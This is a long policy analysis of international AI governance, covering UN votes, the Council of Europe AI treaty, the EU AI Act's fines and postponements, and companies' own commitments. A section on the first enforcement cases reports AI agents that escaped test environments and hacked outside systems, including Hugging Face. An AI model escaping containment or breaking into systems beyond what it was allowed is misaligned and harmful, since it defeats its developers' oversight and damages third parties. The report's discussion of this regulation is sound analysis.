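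Under the Guiding Principles, a company that can't deal with every problem at once should start with the most severe harm to people. Ordinary risk management might lead to a different order. If wrong scores had made 40 families homeless, none of whom could afford a lawyer, and a billing error had annoyed a customer worth $5 million a year, a manager protecting the company's income would fix the billing first.

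Due diligence therefore directs a company's attention to externalities, but the company still pays for the corrections while the families receive most of the benefit. Almost 15 years after the Council endorsed the Guiding Principles, few companies in UNESCO's disclosure study reported a human rights impact assessment for AI. Some countries have made parts of the system compulsory. France in 2017 and Germany in 2021 passed laws that require large companies to carry out due diligence, including on their suppliers. So soft law can become binding, although it took six years in France and ten in Germany.

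### The vote on Russia's draft

Seven weeks after Resolution 63/15, the General Assembly's Second Committee divided over a Russian draft on AI governance that also endorsed human rights. The committee, which handles economic and development questions and includes every UN member, approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. These figures come from EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release of 25 November. Russian media counted 42 abstentions, but 47 is more likely because it brings the total to 183, about the same as in other votes at the meeting.

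The draft has 13 paragraphs, according to *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета. It affirms the UN's role as a place to discuss civilian uses of AI and supports respect for human rights at every stage of an AI system's life. It also covers support for the Panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar were among the countries that voted for it.

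Little of this seems controversial, and the reported objections were mostly about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. That process was probably the 2027 review of the Compact. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

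The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Such preferences can matter commercially. A UN preference for open models, for example, would help developers that publish their models, many of them Chinese, and would be less welcome to American companies that sell access to theirs.

Russia denied that the draft would duplicate existing work. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told the state news agency that the countries supporting it wanted to develop "without being dictated to by a handful of states and corporations" (Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026)). He also accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay decisions, particularly on sharing technology. He added that AI should not become the monopoly of chosen states or companies (Алешин's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией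 резолюцию по ИИ* (2026)).

Such a close division is new. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote, and more than 120 other states backed it (Mishra, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024). As recently as November 2025, the Second Committee approved a text on information technology for development by 174 votes to 2, with one abstention (UN General Assembly, *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee*, 2025).

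Russia's sponsorship must explain some of the change. Many Western governments have been reluctant to support Russian initiatives since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The vote is therefore poor evidence that 57 countries reject human rights in AI, or that North Korea is committed to them. It suggests that governments that use the same terms will still fight over who leads the discussion. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026.

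### What governments want from global rules

The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, together with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. It warned of a global regime that would exercise "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. On 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

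This position has an economic basis. Many of the leading developers are American, so a strict global rule would cost American companies more than most. According to the Arms Control Association, the position also reflects technology executives' claims that even mild international controls threaten their work. But the US government has been voting against much else at the UN. In the same week as the Russian draft, it opposed several texts unrelated to AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026). Its vote on AI partly reflects a general distrust of UN development resolutions.

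China has sought closer ties with the countries that feel left out. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries to build AI capacity, which the United States also supported. According to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026), China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization two years later with 29 signatory countries. That is 15% of the UN's membership. China probably hopes to gain customers for its technology and influence over international rules, while the United States restricts its access to advanced chips. Its partners may gain too, if they get computing power or training that nobody else offers.

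Many UN member states have little AI infrastructure of their own. Camelli and de Mooij cite a report by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, which found that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. More than 150 countries have no such centres. Camelli and de Mooij also count 118 countries outside the existing international initiatives on AI governance. A health ministry in one of these countries may worry more about whether its hospitals can ever afford a model than about whether the developer tests it for two more months.

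Developing countries did not vote as a bloc, however. In the Second Committee, Cuba said these countries needed a meaningful role in making AI and setting its rules. Mexico voted for the draft but asked governments to respect the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Dialogue. Governments need to pay for experts and their flights to make full use of their right to speak in New York.

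### How the race repeats between states

A government can require all of its companies to test their models, so that none can undercut the others by skipping the tests. But the government then faces the same problem with other governments that each company had with its rivals.

Suppose two countries each have a frontier developer, and releasing a model without two months of testing creates a small risk of a worldwide disaster, with expected damage of $100 billion. Each of the two countries would bear $10 billion of this, and the rest of the world $80 billion. A government that lets its developer skip the tests wins $30 billion of business from the other country. After subtracting its $10 billion share of the added expected damage, it gains $20 billion whatever the other government does. If both governments let their developers skip the tests, the business gains cancel out. Each country is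 left with $20 billion of expected damage, and the rest of the world, which had no choice, with $160 billion.

The United States and China could both gain from an agreement to require tests, if each could check that the other was keeping it. They took some first steps in autumn 2026. After a September summit, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither phrase specifies how long developers should test a model.

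An incident channel is still worth having. If an American model began attacking Chinese banks by accident, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. The channel would have less effect on the decision to release the model, because it is used after something has gone wrong.

A deal between only two countries could also be too weak to protect the others. If the tests in the example cost each country $25 billion, the two governments would prefer to skip them and accept $20 billion of damage each, even though testing would cost them $50 billion in total and spare the world $200 billion of damage. The other countries would have to make testing worthwhile for the two, by paying part of the cost or by refusing to buy untested models.

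### Universal membership and slow decisions

Camelli and de Mooij concede that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards, but they favor the UN because only it brings together the governments of countries that build AI and of those that only live with its effects. They propose a single agreement with annexes, including a common framework for testing frontier models and rules on what developers should disclose. Such an agreement would bear much more directly on a developer's decision to release a model than anything the UN has adopted so far.

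Time is the most serious difficulty. Governments took almost 22 months after adopting the Compact to hold the first Dialogue, which was only a discussion. On 24 November 2026 Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that Guterres wanted countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, so that humanity keeps control of the technology. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline. The deadline falls soon after the review of the Compact begins, which gives governments an occasion to act, but the Second Committee's vote suggests that they may spend much of the year arguing about the agenda.

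Bodies with no power to prescribe policy have sometimes helped bring about international agreements. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate treaty in 1992. That was quick for a treaty, but global emissions continued to rise for decades. The AI Panel might similarly help governments agree on what the dangers are, but each country would still benefit from letting others bear the cost of reducing them.

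The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, dealt with that advantage. Members restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, and a fund later helped poorer members pay for alternatives. Every UN member eventually joined. Governments had an easier task than they would with AI, because relatively few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were becoming available. Still, the protocol began with a smaller group and made staying out expensive, so it did not need every country to agree at the start. Governments that wanted common tests for AI could similarly admit only tested models to their own markets.

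## Two binding texts from Europe: the Council of Europe treaty and the EU AI Act

The European Union comes closest to using its market in this way. Its AI Act applies to any company that sells AI systems or models in the EU, wherever it is based, and regulators can fine companies that break it. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states that deals mainly with human rights, adopted an international treaty on AI in May 2024, the same month EU governments gave the AI Act final approval. Both are binding, but the treaty lets each government decide how far to bind companies.

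### What the treaty requires

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law has seven principles: dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. They resemble the principles in earlier soft law, but a state that ratifies the treaty has a legal duty to act on them. The state must identify and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider banning uses that are incompatible with them. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to learn enough about it to challenge the result. If a ministry used software to stop disability payments, for example, a claimant could ask what part the software played and contest the decision.

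The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security, though those activities must still respect international law. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty sets no fines, but each state must set up its own oversight, report on what it has done and attend a conference with the other states.

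Under Article 3, states must apply the whole treaty to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For all other companies, states can either apply the treaty's principles and duties or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. Each state announces its choice in a declaration, which it can change later. If a private bank uses AI to decide on mortgages, one state could give the bank's customers the same rights as the benefit claimant, while another could declare that its existing consumer law was enough.

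This clause was a compromise. Governments negotiated the treaty from 2022 to March 2024 in a committee that also included the EU and 11 countries outside the Council of Europe, among them the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The United States wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies unless a state chose to include companies, and press reports listed Canada and the United Kingdom among the supporters of this position. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted companies included, as they would be under the AI Act. Dozens of civil-society organisations agreed with the Commission, but they could not attend the drafting sessions because the committee had closed them at the United States' request. Shortly before the last meeting, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned that the draft was so general that countries would inevitably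 apply it differently.

The compromise secured American participation, at least for a while. The United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Israel, Norway, Iceland, Georgia, Moldova, Andorra and San Marino signed on 5 September 2024. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. China took no part in the negotiations. The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. It was still not in force a year after the signing ceremony. American ratification looks unlikely because Joe Biden's government signed the treaty and his successor opposes robust regulation. European negotiators may therefore have weakened the text for a country that will never be bound by it.

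### What the AI Act prohibits and requires

The EU intends to carry out the treaty mainly through the AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk. The Act sets no specific requirements for most systems, such as spam filters. According to ITM (2025), a German institute for technology and media law, an estimate made when the Commission drafted the law put 85% of systems in this group.

| Rule | Example of what it affects | Applies from | Highest fine (share of worldwide turnover or fixed sum, whichever is higher) |
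|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Software that detects anger in the voices of call-centre staff | February 2025 | 7% or €35 million |
| New bans on AI for sexual images without consent and for child abuse material | An app that "undresses" a classmate in a photograph | December 2026 | 7% or €35 million |
| Duties to inform people | A chatbot that customers could mistake for a person | August 2026 | 3% or €15 million |
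| High-risk systems in sensitive areas | Software that ranks job applicants | December 2027 | 3% or €15 million |
| High-risk systems in products | AI that controls the safety brake of a lift | August 2028 | 3% or €15 million |
| General-purpose models | A large language model that other companies build on | August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | 3% or €15 million |

The bans are narrower than short summaries suggest. Employers and schools may not use AI to detect emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but the Act does not ban shops from using it on customers. Unlike UNESCO, the EU defines social scoring, and it bans the practice only when a score leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what the person did. For example, a city could not refuse a child a nursery place because software had lowered the parents' score for unpaid parking tickets.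 Regulators still have to judge each case on its facts, according to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

High-risk systems are legal, but their makers will have to meet extra requirements. A company that sells hiring software, for example, will have to assess its risks, check the training data for bias, keep records and design the product so that a person can overrule it. In most sensitive areas, the company checks its own compliance without an outside auditor.

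All developers of general-purpose models must document how they built them, publish a summary of the training data and tell business customers what the models can do. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists such risks as chemical and biological incidents, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If tests showed that a new model could help an amateur shut down a hospital's network, the developer would have to reduce that risk. But the Act does not set a minimum testing period. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, reports that most leading Western developers, though not Meta, have signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply.

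### What a fine of 3% is worth

*Article 101* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with $60 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $1.8 billion.

Suppose this company's new model will bring in an extra $500 million a month, or $300 million in profit after computing costs. Releasing it one month early, without the legally required tests, earns $300 million, and releasing it two months early earns $600 million. The table subtracts the expected penalty from these profits for four probabilities that the company receives the maximum fine.

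| Probability of the maximum fine | Expected penalty | Result of releasing one month early | Result of releasing two months early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $90 million | Gain of $210 million | Gain of $510 million |
| 10% | $180 million | Gain of $120 million | Gain of $420 million |
| 20% | $360 million | Loss of $60 million | Gain of $240 million |
| 40% | $720 million | Loss of $420 million | Loss of $120 million |

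To deter the company, the probability would have to exceed one in six for one month and one in three for two. Those figures are probably too low. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so it may set the fine well below the maximum. If it imposed half the maximum, the probabilities needed to deter the company would double. The Commission also has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This process could take years, but the company would receive the extra revenue immediately.

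The Commission can also impose a stronger sanction by restricting a model's sale in the EU or ordering its withdrawal. If a fifth of the company's turnover came from the EU, losing that market for three months would cost it $3 billion in sales, well above the maximum fine. But European hospitals and businesses that relied on the model would also lose access to it, which makes the threat harder to carry out.

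### Lobbying and the withdrawn liability law

Companies can also reduce the expected penalty by changing the law. In October 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl calculated from the EU's lobbying register that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year to lobby the EU, up from €113 million two years earlier. The figure covers all digital policy, and companies declare their own spending. Meta, the largest spender, declared about €10 million. Spending that much would be a good investment for the company in the example if it reduced the chance of the maximum fine by even one percentage point, which would save an expected $18 million.

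Spending alone does not show influence, but some of what companies lobbied for is public. In 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper, revealed by *Time* in 2023, arguing that its general-purpose model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The final Act does not put such models in the high-risk category, but other companies had made the same argument, so the outcome can't be attributed to OpenAI alone. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, which had promising developers of their own, proposed replacing binding duties for these models with codes of conduct. The final Act kept the duties binding, and a voluntary code now explains how to meet them.

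The clearest loss for supporters of regulation was a separate liability directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's breach of its duties caused the harm. This would have helped, for example, a rejected job applicant who cannot see how the employer's software works. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for it, accused the Commission of giving in to large technology companies.

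Another directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes producers liable for defective software, including AI. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but the rejected applicant would have to seek a remedy under discrimination law.

### How the EU postponed the high-risk rules

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to suspend the AI Act's main duties for two years. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November to simplify the Act, gave them much of what they asked for. Parliament approved the amended text on 16 June 2026 and member states approved it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply.

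The final law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), postpones those rules by 16 months for systems in sensitive areas, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for AI in products, to 2 August 2028. It also weakens companies' duty to train their staff in AI and moves machinery out of the Act's main regime into separate product rules, which must include similar safeguards by August 2028. Industrial companies had pressed for such relief. At a trade fair in Hanover that April, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called for lighter rules on industrial AI, and the head of Siemens warned that his company would otherwise favour investments in the United States and China (Mulrenan, *Setting the standards for AI*, 2026).

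The omnibus makes concessions to industry, but it also gives the Commission's AI Office more power over some AI systems and adds the two bans on sexual images. The bans cover apps built to produce such images, as well as other systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them because the developer lacks adequate safeguards.

A company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a new reason to launch early and then leave the design alone. A maker of hiring software for private employers, for example, would benefit from launching in November 2027 instead of January 2028, and might then put off a redesign that would reduce bias.

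### The arguments over the delay

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the same explanation. The argument is reasonable, because a small company told to make its software "accurate" and "robust" would have had to guess what an inspector would accept, and might have paid a consultant to design a process that the standards later made useless. But company employees hold many of the seats on the committees that write those standards, and some companies have less reason to finish them quickly if late standards can postpone a law.

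Estimates of compliance costs differ. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that compliance and verification would add €9,000 to €14,500, or 5% to 9%, to the cost of a high-risk system worth €170,000. A study for the Commission found that setting up a quality management system would cost a company without one another €193,000 to €330,000. That is trivial for a company with a turnover of $60 billion but could ruin a start-up with one product. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, put the total much higher, at €31 billion over five years. Researchers behind the Commission's study objected that this estimate applied the costs to far too many systems and ignored what companies were already doing.

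The cost argument is therefore strongest for small companies that make high-risk systems. It barely applies to frontier developers, whose duties the omnibus did not postpone. Threats to invest elsewhere are also weak evidence, because a company gains by making them even if it doesn't intend to leave.

Rights groups object that the people affected by these systems will have to wait for the new safeguards. Mulrenan reports that Amnesty International called the wider package of proposals "an unprecedented rollback of rights online". If one hiring program screens 50,000 applicants a month, a 16-month delay means it will screen 800,000 people without those safeguards.

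Amnesty's best evidence comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Its software treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Supporters of the delay can point out that data protection and discrimination law still apply, and the Dutch data protection authority did fine the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality. But the fine came in December 2021, years after families had lost their savings and in some cases their homes. Under the high-risk rules, such faults are supposed to be found before officials use the software.

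The delay also affects companies that prepared on time. Suppose two makers of hiring software faced the August 2026 deadline, and one spent €300,000 on compliance while the other waited. The one that waited now has another 16 months to spend that money on its product instead. At the next deadline, both will have reason to expect another postponement.

### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office has been able to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but these powers may have had some effect earlier. In spring 2026 Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and a Commission spokesperson said that the coming powers would secure access if necessary, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic agreed in June after months of requests, The Next Web reports. It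 may have had other reasons, but if it expected to be compelled in August, it gave up little by agreeing two months earlier.

The first cases concern two incidents from that summer. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model reached the internet during tests and broke into the systems of three organisations. Foo reported on 31 July that the Commission was already in talks with both companies (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Refusing such a request or giving a misleading answer can itself lead to a fine.

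On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not found that either company broke the law.

Both cases may depend on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service. A Commission official replied that the EU would not enforce the Act during tests, but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office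 Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both views and the Commission's comparison to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Other parts of the Act offer the Commission some support. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to reduce risks that arise from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, was one of the two that broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, it would be harder for the company to invoke the exemption for that model. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply as soon as a company starts using a system internally. On that reading, a developer that let an unreleased model write its software could have duties before it had any customers.

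If the courts accept Scannell's interpretation, a developer could spend less on containing its models during tests without risking a fine under the Act. The Commission's interpretation would discourage that, but a company wouldn't know whether it was liable until something had escaped. The Council of Europe's negotiators anticipated the problem better when they excluded potentially harmful tests from their research exemption. Their treaty would still let each government decide what to require of a company like OpenAI.

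Politics could reduce the chance of a fine as much as the law does. After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. The EU sells roughly €500 billion of goods a year to the United States, so each extra percentage point of tariff would cost European exporters and their American customers a combined €5 billion or so a year, far more than the largest possible fine on the company in the example.

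Bertuzzi notes that the AI Office also has limited staff and must compete with industry for experts. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, told Bertuzzi that enforcement "should not be headline-driven". She fears that the AI Office will spend all its resources on hacking and loss of control and neglect fundamental rights. A model that gives worse financial advice to women than to men might go unnoticed for years, unlike an escaped agent, which makes news immediately.

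### What the European ethics advisers proposed

On 16 November 2026 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, two independent bodies that advise the Commission, published the Ethics Advice Mechanism's joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. Four months earlier, the omnibus had postponed some of the AI Act's most important duties. The two bodies want the EU to enforce the Act effectively and not to compromise existing laws, and they describe safety and security as "absolute prerequisites" for developing and using AI.

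Their most practical proposal is to let lower-risk applications move faster, while requiring stronger tests, human oversight and effective safeguards for systems that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to withdraw. A company could then release a better translation tool quickly but would have to spend longer testing an agent that makes bank payments. Reversibility is a useful criterion for frontier developers because a company can switch off a faulty model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall one it has published for anyone to download.

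The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI without relying on the companies that make it or on foreign organisations, and to learn from near misses as well as accidents. With better evaluation, the AI Office would detect more breaches, which would raise the expected penalty even if the fines stayed the same. The Commission does not have to follow this advice.

Sandra Wachter, a law professor at Oxford, thinks that reducing risk is too modest an aim. In *Optimising for happiness in EU technology policy*, the Institute for Ethics in AI's summary of a November seminar, she and her co-authors argue that the public already subsidises the AI industry through tax breaks, land, data and weaker laws. They say governments should require companies that want such support to predict measurable benefits for public happiness, and should hold them to those predictions. This would reward good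 conduct instead of only punishing bad. But happiness depends on many things besides AI, so a company that missed its target could easily blame something else.

### Whether the rules spread abroad

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's influence on rules elsewhere. Other governments may copy an EU law, or companies may follow it worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making several.

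There is good evidence that other countries are copying the AI Act. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Mulrenan that Peru and Vietnam have adopted laws based on it. Brazil has proposed one, and South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has much in common with the Act. But South Korea did not copy the penalties, and its maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,000, would not deter a company that earns $300 million by releasing a model a month early. Sönke Lund, a lawyer in Barcelona, told Mulrenan that the Brussels effect is weakest in the United States and China, the two countries where it matters most.

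Companies' behaviour is harder to predict. Among companies in UNESCO's disclosure study that name an AI framework, about half cite the AI Act, including many from outside the EU. Companies can cheaply reuse written policies and documents in other countries, but delaying a release there loses them sales. If the company in the example needed two more months to satisfy European rules, waiting everywhere would cost it $1 billion in sales, while waiting only in the EU, with a fifth of the market, would cost $200 million. It would probably release the model elsewhere first. Bertuzzi expects some advanced models to reach Europe a few weeks late for this reason. Customers in Brazil or Kenya would then use the model before the European tests were complete, although they would benefit later if those tests revealed a fault and the company corrected it worldwide.

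## Promises that AI companies made for themselves

A company that makes its own rules can apply them everywhere it does business from the day it publishes them, without waiting for other countries to copy a European law. Its staff also know the product better than any regulator does. But the company can withdraw a promise just as quickly. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each made promises that later became expensive to keep.

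### Google's exclusion of weapons

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel it, and at least a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let the contract expire, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

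Google published its AI principles a few days later. Besides seven general objectives, the principles listed four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technologies mainly meant to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose goes against international law and human rights. The wording left room for some military work, because software that finds vehicles in drone footage can help an army kill people without having injury as its "principal purpose". Google also warned that the list "may evolve".

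In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the Pentagon required. If Google had a one in ten chance of winning, withdrawing cost it up to $1 billion in expected revenue.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list. *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, gave three reasons: AI had become a general-purpose technology, bodies such as the G7 and ISO now published common frameworks, and democracies should lead in a "global competition taking place for AI leadership". The last reason applies the race dynamic to countries. The reference to common frameworks is less convincing, because the G7's code for developers and ISO/IEC 42001 are looser than Google's list and do not exclude weapons.

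Google still promises to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it now weighs each project's benefits against its risks. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) calls the remaining reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That is a little harsh, since the old list relied on the same undefined principles. But it is harder for an outsider to check how Google weighs benefits against risks than to check whether it is building weapons, which the old list ruled out.

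In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Under the contract, the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher quoted in Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), says Google must remove technical safeguards that prevent a lawful use the government wants.

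In February, Google left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reports. Ethical review apparently still influenced the decision about a product built as a weapon, but not the decision to give the customer general access to a model with many uses.

Employees protested again, with much less effect. About 1,000 signed the new letter, roughly 0.5% of the workforce, compared with almost 5% in 2018. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists where they used to organise. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and that refusing them could be risky, as Anthropic had already found.

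### Anthropic's refusal and its price

Anthropic's model Claude was the first frontier model on the US government's classified networks, according to the company's chief executive in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Anthropic's contract terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The early dates below come from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

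| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, orders it to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Amodei three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products |
| 3–6 March | Hegseth declares Claude a "supply chain risk", and the department orders its removal within 180 days |
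| 27 August | A federal judge in San Francisco rules for Anthropic under one law |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington rules for the Pentagon under another, by two votes to one |
| October | Anthropic asks the appeals court to reconsider |

Amodei argued that limiting surveillance to what is legal was not enough, because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. An analyst might need weeks to build a picture of one person's life from such records, while an AI system could do it for millions of people. He objected to the weapons use mainly on technical grounds, writing that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve them.

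Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon replied that it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing humans from targeting decisions. It objected to letting a supplier restrict lawful operations. There is a good democratic argument for this position, because Americans can vote out a president but not the head of Anthropic. Pope Leo's complaint that a few people in AI companies choose values for everyone also applies. But Anthropic only declined to sell its product for two uses, and the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else.

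Anthropic's limits are also narrower than a universal standard would be. UNESCO's Recommendation opposes mass surveillance of anyone, while Anthropic's prohibition protects only people in the United States, and Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work. Leo wants to ban autonomous weapons, but Amodei thinks they "may prove critical for our national defense" once they are reliable.

The immediate cost was a contract worth up to $200 million, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic could afford to lose it, since its annual revenue was running at about $14 billion that month. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation before a planned sale of shares to the public. The company made that estimate in a dispute where a large loss helps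 its case.

The refusal also brought Anthropic some customers. OpenAI, which had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, quickly signed its own deal with the Pentagon. Some users boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior OpenAI employee resigned, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic". For a time, Anthropic's Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Anthropic couldn't have counted on those downloads when it refused, and it knew that the Pentagon had threatened to blacklist it, though a sceptic could still call the refusal good marketing.

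The courts have not settled the matter. In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She struck down Trump's ban and the order that stopped military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, but it could not punish Anthropic by interfering with the company's unrelated business (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The majority in Washington saw no retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation.

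If both rulings stand, contractors can use Claude for other work but not in the Pentagon's systems. However, the rulings may not both stand. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full appeals court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Penalties usually give companies a reason to keep safeguards, but in this dispute the government penalised the company that kept one, and its competitors could see that agreeing to the Pentagon's demands was safer. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the decision leaves any American company open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon.

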